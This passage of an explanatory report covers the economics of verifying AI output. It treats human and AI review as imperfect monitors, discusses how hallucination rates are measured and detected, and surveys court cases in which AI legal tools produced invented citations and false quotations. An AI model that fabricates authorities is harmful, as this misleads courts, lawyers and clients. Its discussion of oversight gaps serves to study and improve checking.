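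Lijo's AI reviewer behaved more like the physician. In 96 percent of the reviews where it knew the true error rate, it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched from one to the other near the error rate at which a full check became worthwhile. Many real checks may also be close to all-or-nothing. Someone who opens a cited study to see whether it exists has already done most of the work of checking it.

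### Checks that go wrong

A physician who can't find a real study may conclude that the AI invented it. If her check led her to reject 5 percent of sound all-clears, checking would be worthwhile only at hallucination rates between about 12 and 70 percent. At a rate of 10 percent, 44 percent of the all-clears she rejected would be sound, because sound ones are much more common. The assumption that checking never leads her to reject a sound answer therefore matters most for systems that rarely hallucinate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI as a detection task in which people must notice cues and tell them apart, and their beliefs and the downsides of intervening affect how they interpret what they see.

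The model also treats *m* as fixed, but people are worse at finding things that are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling images missed a smaller share of the targets, but raised more false alarms, as the targets became more common. In one study, individuals missed more than half of the targets when 10 percent of the images contained one.

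If hallucinations are similar, *m* falls as the system improves. Suppose the physician catches only 45 percent of hallucinations when the hallucination rate is 10 percent. Checking would then be worthwhile only at rates above 15 percent, so she should already have stopped. If she kept checking without noticing the decline in *m*, she would expect 0.3 percent of patients to suffer harm, but the true figure would be about 0.8 percent.

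Attention may also depend on how recently something went wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents. Right after a visible failure, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but a drop that fast would make any average value of *m* misleading. Participants were often highly confident after missing a defect, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they had checked.

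A second AI can check answers cheaply and without fatigue, but it may share the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to err together, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models that both got a question wrong on one leaderboard chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Changing the type of checker may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models made errors in the same places when grading.

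Even a weak check can be worth using if its cost is low enough. Suppose a second AI exposes only 40 percent of the hallucinations, at a cost of 0.05 per answer. With a hallucination rate of 20 percent, using it alone raises the value of the advice from 3.6 to 4.37, almost as much as the physician's own check does. But she may overrate it. Of the 62 all-clears it passes, 6 are baseless. That is almost 10 percent, enough to justify her own check if she can still catch 80 percent of the remaining baseless ones. If she thought the second AI caught 80 percent of hallucinations, she would expect only about 3 percent of the all-clears to be baseless and would skip her check. To avoid this mistake, she needs to know what share of the first system's actual hallucinations the second one catches. A test with planted errors may overstate that share.

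### When output outgrows the capacity to check

The physician can check as many answers as she likes at a constant cost, but an organization may run out of people able to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this shortage will become the main limit on what AI contributes to the economy. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge steadily reduce the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. The verification cost equals the checker's wage multiplied by the time an error takes to be discovered, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error may be discovered in milliseconds, and a bad investment only after years.

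Experienced people check faster, but they are scarce and expensive. If doubling a checker's experience halves the time and triples the wage, the check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect the shortage to get worse, because AI takes over the junior work that gives people the experience to check. Experts' corrections also become training data, which helps automate more tasks. As output grows, organizations have to check samples instead of everything.

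Some tasks then become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. The physician in the example would ignore an unreliable system whose answers she couldn't feasibly check. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use such systems anyway, because the firms keep the gains and bear only part of the harm. Firms may also use AI to verify AI. More output then counts as verified, but errors that the systems share go undetected. Catalini, interviewed by Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, compares the hidden risk to a debt that eventually comes due.

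The argument is theoretical and includes no estimate of how fast either cost is changing. The paper also points out that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce. In those fields, output can grow a great deal before checking becomes the limit. A fall in the share of output that gets checked could mean that reviewers are overworked, but it could also mean that systems have improved, as in the example of the physician, who stops checking when the system becomes good enough.

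Software development offers the best data on this, because companies record who reviews each change to their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Proposed changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent.

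The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. That fits the benign explanation, but many defects don't lead to reversals, and He and colleagues read the result only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The growing load per reviewer suggests that limited reviewer capacity played a part. Evidence from public code is weaker. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

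AI output can take longer to review than human work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. At the company He and colleagues studied, average review time rose about 12 percent when a developer adopted AI, although this measures elapsed time, not effort.

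Fewer measurements exist outside software. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 reports drafted by AI. They changed only about 8 percent of the text but did not report saving significant time, because they remained responsible for the reports and had to verify all of them. The pilot is very small and relies on the physicians' impressions, but it illustrates why the model applies *k* to every answer checked, correct or not. Lijo also lists results from Goh and colleagues (2025), in which physicians with AI assistance took about two minutes longer per case and scored higher on reasoning. The two minutes are the difference in time for the whole task, so they do not show how much of the extra time was spent checking.

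Two systems can be almost equally accurate and still need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 percent reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's, so the first needed about a third more human review.

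## Measuring how often a system hallucinates

The physician can use her limits, such as 41 percent for following an all-clear without checking it, only if she knows the system's hallucination rate. Published rates seldom measure *h* as defined in the models, because most tests count wrong answers rather than baseless ones. Tests also divide the count by different totals, and the choice of total can affect the rate more than the choice of system.

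### What the rate is a share of

Suppose a system answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. It is wrong on 10 percent of all the questions, 17 percent of those it attempts, and 20 percent of those it does not answer correctly. The physician acts on the answers she receives, so she needs the percentage of attempted answers that are wrong. That percentage is close to *h* on questions with many possible answers. On yes-or-no questions, *h* is about twice that percentage if a baseless answer has an even chance of being right. Both estimates of *h* are somewhat too high if some of the wrong answers came from a real but outdated source.

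Even when a system rarely invents citations, a long document can be likely to contain an invented one. If a system invents 1 percent of its citations, independently of one another, a legal brief with 60 citations has a 45 percent chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of containing at least one invented citation. To bring that chance below 5 percent, the system would have to invent fewer than one citation in a thousand.

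The 45 percent figure assumes that invented citations occur independently of one another. With the same 1 percent average, only 1 percent of briefs would contain an invented citation if the system invented every citation in one brief out of a hundred and none in the others. If no brief contained more than one, 60 percent of briefs would have one. Invented citations probably cluster in briefs on obscure points, where few real cases exist, so 45 percent is more likely too high than too low.

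News reports often subtract a test score from 100 and call the remainder the failure rate. *Google reveals that leading AI chatbots still fail 30% of the time* (Çıtak, 2025) covers Google's FACTS tests, on which the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 68.8 percent. The remaining 31 percent can include questions the model declined to answer, so it is not a hallucination rate. Google reports that the same model scored 83.8 percent on the part of FACTS in which models use a search tool, but that part has its own questions, so the higher score does not show how much searching helps.

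The same model can have very different hallucination rates on different tests. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a leaderboard by the company Vectara that gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash a rate of 3.3 percent for simple summaries. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives the same model a rate of 88 percent on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. For the summaries, the model is given the source text. The 88 percent is calculated only from the questions that the model did not answer correctly.

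### The AA-Omniscience benchmark

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the AA-Omniscience benchmark to measure what models know without web search or other tools. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and business. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others. Models answer in their own words, and another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

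Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that were not correct. The rate measures how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer, separately from how much it knows. A second measure, the net score, adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each incorrect answer, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero.

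In the early November 2026 results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11 percent. Voss gives Carbon's rate as 4.2 percent, apparently confusing the two models, and describes it as a rate "on factual questions", which suggests a share of all questions.

The other rates follow from the published figures. Carbon has a net score of 54, so if *a* is the share of questions it gets right, *a* − 0.11(1 − *a*) = 0.54, and *a* is about 59 percent. Argon is not among the top three on net score, so it gets at most about 48 percent right. If it is the model Voss describes as answering at least 45 percent correctly, its accuracy is between 45 and about 48 percent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68 percent and a net score of 46, so it gets 22 percent wrong.

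| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | about 47% | about 2% | about 51% | 4% | about 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |

These figures come from rounded results and may be off by a point. The last column leaves out partial answers. If every response in the fourth column were a partial answer rather than a refusal, Fable would be wrong in 22 percent of its attempts, and Carbon in 5 percent.

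If the physician used Fable's 69 percent for *h*, she would conclude that its all-clears were not worth following unchecked. But its rate per attempted answer is 24 percent, well below her limit of 41 percent. Neither figure is the rate for questions about surgery. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* makes the reverse mistake, describing the hallucination rate as a share of all answers. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent, which cannot both be shares of all answers because they add up to more than 100 percent. It was wrong on about 40 percent of all the questions and 43 percent of the ones it attempted.

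With this definition, a model's hallucination rate can rise without any new errors. If Fable learned the answers to 1 percent of the questions, all of which it now declines, it would still get 22 percent wrong, but its hallucination rate would rise from 69 to 71 percent. Artificial Analysis combines its tests into an Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience has a weight of 10 percent and the non-hallucination rate 5 percent. Learning those answers would therefore slightly lower Fable's score on the index.

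A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1 percent. A model can reach a rate that low by declining to answer nearly every question it doesn't know the answer to, however many there are.

The figures are imprecise. Argon's 4 percent is about 64 wrong answers among roughly 1,600 questions, so chance alone could move it by a percentage point in either direction. Mistakes in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If the key were wrong on 1 percent of the questions and Argon correctly answered whichever of those it attempted, the key's mistakes would account for about a quarter of Argon's apparent errors.

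When version 1.1 launched, average scores on the published and unpublished questions differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models. A larger gap later would suggest that developers had trained their models on the published questions.

### When a system should decline to answer

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing because "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer. They asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year. On such a test, a chatbot that declined to answer would also have scored zero, but with no chance of guessing correctly.

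A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0, and a wrong answer cost *c* points. A system that is right with probability *p* can expect

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

points from answering, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the examiner sets *c*/(1 + *c*) = *t*, which gives

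*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

A confidence threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, a threshold of 75 percent requires 3, and a threshold of 90 percent requires 9. Without a penalty the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess can raise the score. Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state the threshold so that a system can adjust to it.

The physician's own payoffs, a gain of 10 or a loss of 90, imply a penalty of 9. She therefore wants an all-clear only if the system is at least 90 percent sure.

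A different threshold can greatly change a system's published hallucination rate even if its knowledge stays the same. For example, a calibrated system's confidence might be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across the questions in a test.

| Confidence required to answer | Questions answered | Questions answered correctly | Wrong, per question | Wrong, per attempted answer | Wrong, per question not answered correctly |
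|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 25% | 20% |
| 75% | 25% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 12.5% | 4% |
| 90% | 10% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.6% |

The same system could have a hallucination rate of either 100 percent or 0.6 percent under Artificial Analysis' definition. At the lower rate, it also withholds four out of five of the answers it would have got right.

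The best model in AA-Omniscience also depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, Fable leads the three models in the earlier table with 68 points per 100 questions. At a penalty of 1 point, as in the net score, Carbon leads with 54. At the physician's penalty of 9, Argon leads with about 28 points, Carbon has about 18, and Fable has −130. This comparison assumes each model gives the same answers at every penalty, but a model told about the higher penalty might decline more often.

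Developers seem able to change how often a model declines to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported at the benchmark's launch that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By April 2026, it had measured a hallucination rate of 17 percent for xAI's Grok 4.20. The rate for Google's models fell from 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon in about a year, though the question sets differ, so these two figures are not strictly comparable. Gemini 3 Pro attempted nearly every question, while Argon attempted only about half. Argon's accuracy was no higher, so most of the drop probably comes from declining more often rather than from knowing more.

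### Objections to penalizing wrong answers

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, seems to imply that hallucination is unavoidable and that better tests may therefore not help much, but its result depends on an unusual definition of a fact. According to *Innovation* (2026), a fact in this framework is any statement that can occur in the kind of documents used for training. A model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The framework also leaves out prompts, so the model is never asked a question that it could decline to answer.

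Kalai and colleagues include prompts in their 2025 analysis and still expect training to produce errors, even when the training data contain none. They extend this conclusion to systems that search for information. But a system that can say "I don't know" can avoid an error by giving up the chance of a right answer. The theory therefore doesn't imply a fixed rate of false answers, because developers can trade some right answers for fewer false ones.

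A harder problem is that a penalty helps only if the system can tell which of its answers are doubtful. If it is 95 percent confident in an invented citation, it will give the citation even when the penalty for an error is 9 points. A defender of the proposal can reply that the penalty also rewards developers for making the system's confidence more accurate, whereas a test without one gives them no reason to try.

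Guessing is also useful when someone will check the result. Artificial Analysis makes this point about programming, where an attempt that fails may still be worth making, and contrasts it with factual information, which a model should never make up. The physician's example shows how much checking matters. If she pays 1 unit to check each all-clear and catches 80 percent of the wrong ones, an all-clear with probability *p* of being right is worth

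10*p* − 0.2 × 90(1 − *p*) − 1 = 28*p* − 19.

That is positive when confidence is above 68 percent, so with checking, she should want the system to answer more often than the 90 percent threshold allows.

No single threshold suits every user, or even every answer. At a base rate of 5 percent, the physician should heed any warning that has more than a 10 percent chance of being right. A system that showed only warnings with at least 90 percent confidence would withhold most of the ones she needs. It could instead give her the probability and let her apply her own threshold, but this requires a believable estimate for each answer.

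### Estimating the risk of a single answer

The simplest estimate is the confidence that the system states when asked. Another comes from asking the same question several times and sorting the answers by meaning. If the share of answers in group *j* is *p*ⱼ, their spread, known as semantic entropy, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ.

With natural logarithms, ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, ten different ones give 2.3, and a split of seven, two and one gives 0.8. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing, but low entropy is less informative because, as Kim and colleagues found, a model can repeat the same mistake.

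Researchers can test a model that judges supplied evidence by shuffling the evidence. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) study yes-or-no questions about a set of passages whose order should not matter but in practice changes the probabilities a model assigns. Their rule estimates how much information the passages provide, averaged over several orders. It also estimates how much the model would need to reach a target reliability, starting from the least favorable order. The system answers only if the passages provide at least that much.

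Chlon and colleagues fixed the rule in advance and tested it on 528 new items. The 95 percent confidence intervals were 0 to 0.7 percent for the hallucination rate and 20.6 to 27.9 percent for the abstention rate. In a separate randomized experiment, they gave the model four passages and varied how many supported the answer. Going from zero to three supporting passages raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 percentage points and the accuracy of attempted answers by 45.6 points. This supports the idea that the amount of evidence drives the results.

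The method performs strongly on a narrow task. It needs a reference for what counts as correct, such as a database lookup, a human reviewer or a well-calibrated checking system, so it doesn't cover free-form answers that lack one. Chlon and colleagues do not claim the rule is calibrated for every model family.

The detector in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) instead measures how the probability a model assigns to an answer changes once the model has read the evidence. If the answer rests on the evidence, that probability should rise. The detector combines the size of this change with semantic entropy and several related measures. Singha tested it on 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls, each with a correct answer and a false one. He made the false answers by, for instance, changing a revenue figure or naming the wrong executive.

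A user of such a detector chooses what share of answers to accept, called the coverage. When Singha accepted only the 30 percent of answers that the detector ranked safest, 3.3 percent of them were false, compared with 43.3 percent when he ranked by entropy alone. At 90 percent coverage, the figures were 44.4 and 51.1 percent. No detector could have done better than 44.4 percent at that coverage, because at most 100 of the 180 accepted answers could be correct.

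The comparison at 30 percent coverage is less impressive than it looks. With the full detector, 2 of 60 answers were false, against 26 of 60 with entropy alone, but 2 out of 60 is still compatible with a true error rate of 11 percent. Entropy alone also had little chance of telling correct answers from false ones, because entropy as Singha defines it depends on the question and the evidence, which were the same for both answers to each question. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well entropy catches a model's own inventions.

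Singha used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and acknowledges that part of his detector checks for the kind of contradiction he had written into the false answers. On a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, the detector did only slightly better than chance. Given one false and one correct answer, it ranked the false one as riskier 59 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. Claude 3 Haiku's word probabilities were unavailable, so Singha substituted rough guesses. The detector may therefore be useless for models without available word probabilities.

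The study also gives a reason to distrust a model's apparent certainty. In Singha's data, the risk of hallucination was higher when the model gave its most likely words a higher probability, after controlling for the detector's other measures. But the measures overlap heavily, so the effect of any one is hard to isolate.

Even if the detector worked equally well in medicine, the physician should not choose the setting with the fewest errors. At 30 percent coverage, it accepted 58 of Singha's 100 correct answers and 2 of the 100 false ones. If it accepted sound and baseless all-clears at those two rates, respectively, and the hallucination rate were 20 percent, she would keep about 32 of the 56 sound all-clears per 100 patients and almost none of the 10 baseless ones. Her payoff would be 3.2 per patient, less than the 3.6 she gets by following every all-clear, because she would turn away too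 many patients whom surgery would help.

A looser setting works better for her. In Singha's main test, the detector flagged 93 percent of the false answers and about 22 percent of the correct ones. If she rejected every flagged all-clear, her payoff would rise to 4.2 per patient. If she instead checked the flagged all-clears herself and followed the rest, her payoff would be about 4.9, compared with 4.54 for checking everything. She would also make 22 checks per 100 patients instead of 66. The detector would add 12 calls to the model per answer, which Singha estimates would cost about one cent.

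## How often AI legal research is wrong

Hallucination is easier to measure in law than in most fields, because anyone with access to a legal database can check whether a case exists and what the court decided. The evidence comes from tests in which researchers question a system, and from court decisions about filings that contained invented material. Only the tests give a rate, although news reports often treat the count of court decisions as one.

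### Tests of chatbots and research tools

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked general-purpose chatbots with no legal database to search about randomly chosen US federal cases. Easy questions asked whether a case existed or who wrote the opinion, and harder ones asked about the substance of the decision. An answer counted as a hallucination if it conflicted with the legal record. Where no record supplied an answer, the researchers repeated the question and looked for contradictions, which catches only some errors. GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time and Meta's Llama 2 88 percent. An earlier version of the paper, without GPT-4, gave 69 percent as the lowest rate, so people cite both 58 and 69 percent.

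Most federal cases are obscure, and the chatbots did better on Supreme Court cases than on lower-court cases. A lawyer who asked mainly about leading cases would therefore have seen lower error rates than these.

Companies that sell legal research tools claimed to have dealt with hallucination through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and then writes its answer from what it finds. In 2023 LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh and Surani (2024) tested that claim in *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study that put 202 questions to three commercial tools. Some questions concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and others contained a false premise that a good answer would correct.

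In this study, an answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The resulting hallucination rate is closer to *h* than most published figures because it includes true statements that the cited case does not support. Refusals and answers without supporting citations counted as incomplete.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17 percent of the 202 questions, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research on 33 percent, and GPT-4, without a legal database, on 43 percent. With this many questions, chance alone could move the 17 percent figure by about 5 points in either direction and the 33 percent figure by 6 or 7.

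Here too, the hallucination rate depends on whether the total includes incomplete answers. Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent, so about 21 percent of its complete answers were hallucinations (17 of 82). For the Westlaw tool, which answered 42 percent accurately, the share was 44 percent. Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI across all questions, but it gave incomplete answers to more than 60 percent of them, so more than 40 percent of its complete answers were hallucinations. A lawyer who acted on those complete answers would have been misled about twice as often as one who acted on complete answers from Lexis+ AI.

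### Applying the 2024 rates to 2026 tools

Recent sources still cite the range of 17 to 33 percent. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) repeated it in January, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gave it in June as the rate at which AI legal research tools hallucinate. The library cites a 2025 journal article, which makes the figures look newer than they are, since the same range appeared in the article's May 2024 version.

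The chatbots that Dahl and colleagues tested are several generations old. On AA-Omniscience, which includes legal questions, two leading models of 2026 were wrong in about 4 and 24 percent of their attempts. Those questions are not about random federal cases, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, a leading model's error rate on ordinary legal questions is probably far below 58 to 88 percent, especially if it can search. A model that rarely declines to answer might still do badly on an obscure trial-court decision it cannot look up.

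Without repeating the test, it is hard to tell even whether the legal research tools now hallucinate more or less often. Court decisions show that they still do it. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such decisions in an online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. On 28 April 2026, two federal courts in California sanctioned lawyers over invented cases, and Charlotin lists the tools as CoCounsel from Thomson Reuters and Lexis+ Protégé from LexisNexis. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, describes an appeals court ruling from the same month, *Farris*. Counsel in that case admitted using CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted providers.

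According to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Charlotin compared legal tech vendors' past and present marketing and found that most had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

A law firm that needs a current figure could test its tool on 200 questions from past matters whose answers its lawyers have already confirmed. The result would be about as precise as the 2024 study's and would reflect the firm's work better, since Magesh and Surani chose many of their questions to expose weaknesses.

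### The court record

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which the court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content, and discussed the use of AI more than in passing. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court, and many entries record only a warning rather than a penalty.

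Vaquill AI downloaded the data on 12 October 2026, when the database listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States. People representing themselves account for 885 of the US entries, or 59 percent, and lawyers for 587. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) describes a separate count of Canadian decisions, in which self-represented people account for a higher share, 83 percent.

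An analysis published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society examined 114 US cases from the database as of October 2025. Ninety percent of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. The plaintiff's side made 56 percent of the errors and the defense made 31 percent. Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026) reports that Sullivan & Cromwell, a large Wall Street firm, also apologized to a judge in April 2026 for about three dozen errors, some of which it called clerical.

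Some of the false authorities end up in judges' and arbitrators' decisions. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia vacated a trial court's order in *Payne v. The State*, and the database lists both the prosecutor and the judge as AI users. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April because it relied on nonexistent authorities.

Most of the recorded errors are fabrications. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors. Fabricated citations made up 53 percent, misrepresentations of real cases 26 percent, and false quotations 20 percent. These shares probably overstate how common fabrication is, because a quick search exposes a nonexistent case, while someone has to read a real case to discover that a brief misrepresents it. If opponents were twice as likely to notice a fabricated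 citation as a misrepresentation, the two would be about equally common in the filings.

### Whether the count is rising or falling

Two reports from 2026 appear to conflict. Legal Reader, citing the database, reports 574 US cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's finding that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026.

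Both can be right. For example, if the United States had 300 cases in the first quarter and 274 in the second, the half-year total would exceed that of 2025 even though the quarterly number had begun to fall.

By Vaquill AI's count, the database has 4 US entries involving a lawyer for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to October. The number of these entries per day more than doubled from 2025 to 2026.

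Growth within 2026 looks much weaker. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a worldwide total of 712 decisions on 29 December 2025. The database had 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, so it grew by about 5.3 decisions a day in the first period and 5.0 in the second, which suggests the rate levelled off or fell slightly. But these figures reflect when Charlotin added a decision, not when a court issued it, so they cannot confirm the quarterly falls.

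The delay also makes the most recent quarter look smaller than it is. Bloomberg Government dated about 90 percent of its 712 decisions, or roughly 640, to 2025. If the US share was the same 68 percent as in October 2026, the later figure of 526 US cases for 2025 implies about 770 worldwide, which means about a sixth of the 2025 decisions entered the database after the year ended. Keckley's report appeared less than four weeks after the third quarter closed, so part of that quarter's fall may disappear as more decisions are added. The delay is less likely to explain the fall in the second quarter.

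Counts from two other countries show no such decline. Droit-inc reports 104 Canadian decisions for all of 2025 and 146 for January to late September 2026. In the United Kingdom, a barrister's tracker of suspected and confirmed cases rose from 76 on 3 September (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) to 100 on 28 October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Both countries are small compared with the United States, so their counts are compatible with a worldwide fall. The best reading is that 2026 has had many more cases than 2025 and that the worldwide number probably peaked early in 2026, though how far it has fallen since is uncertain.

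### Why a count of cases is not a hallucination rate

Several things have to happen before a hallucination becomes an entry in the database. The number of entries is roughly

*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* × *d*,

where *N* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *s* is the share of those whose draft contains a hallucination, *u* is the share of such drafts that go to court uncorrected, and *d* is the share of those that end up in the database. Very different values can produce the same count.

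| | AI-assisted filings (*N*) | Drafts with a hallucination (*s*) | Filed uncorrected (*u*) | Recorded (*d*) | Entries (*C*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common use, careful checking | 1,000,000 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2,000 |
| Rarer use, poor checking | 100,000 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 2,000 |

These values are invented, and none of the four is known for any country. The second row has four times the hallucination rate of the first.

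The last factor is probably small. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives three reasons why the database misses cases: many hallucinations go unnoticed, judges do not mention every one that they or the parties notice, and most US decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find.

A Louisiana case from May 2026 shows how the second and third factors differ. According to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a course. If he had checked the new draft against the cases, Claude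 would have hallucinated just as much, but the case would not be in the database.

For the same reason, the court record is poor evidence that specialized legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots, although The Straits Times reads it as suggesting this. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. If lawyers prepared twice as many filings with ChatGPT as with the legal products, the legal products would have more entries per filing. The legal products may well still be more reliable, as Magesh and Surani found in 2024. The large share of self-represented people in the record also doesn't prove that they check less than lawyers do, since they may use AI more.

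A falling count is equally ambiguous. The tools may be inventing fewer cases, or users may have begun to check. Judges may also have stopped writing about the problem. The database leaves out passing references, so a judge who strikes a brief in one line adds nothing to it. Or the errors may have become harder to spot, as they would if tools stopped inventing cases but still misdescribed real ones. The count could also rise while filings improved. Charlotin has built software that checks references automatically, and if many opponents used such software, they could catch more of the remaining errors.

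A random sample of briefs would separate some of these explanations. If researchers looked up every citation in 1,000 briefs and found an invented case in 20 of them, they could estimate that between about 1 and 3 percent of briefs are affected. That estimate wouldn't depend on which cases judges chose to write about. It would still combine the tools' errors with the users' failure to check, so researchers would also need the drafts to isolate the tools' share.

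### *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*

In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer in New York, asked a federal court to dismiss a trademark suit against his client, Affable Avenue. Two days later Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, emailed him a list of false citations in the brief and asked him to withdraw it. Feldman promised to correct it but gave no date, and asked MacMull to check a new draft. MacMull refused and told the court.

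Judge Katherine Polk Failla's opinion in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* describes a hearing at which she remarked that a quarter of the cited cases did not exist, and Feldman corrected her, saying it was 14 out of 60. He said he had found cases through online searches, put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. He also said he didn't have time to visit a bar association library, where he could have used the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis. The judge disbelieved much of his account, but said that even if all of it were true, he would have broken the rules by citing cases without reading them.

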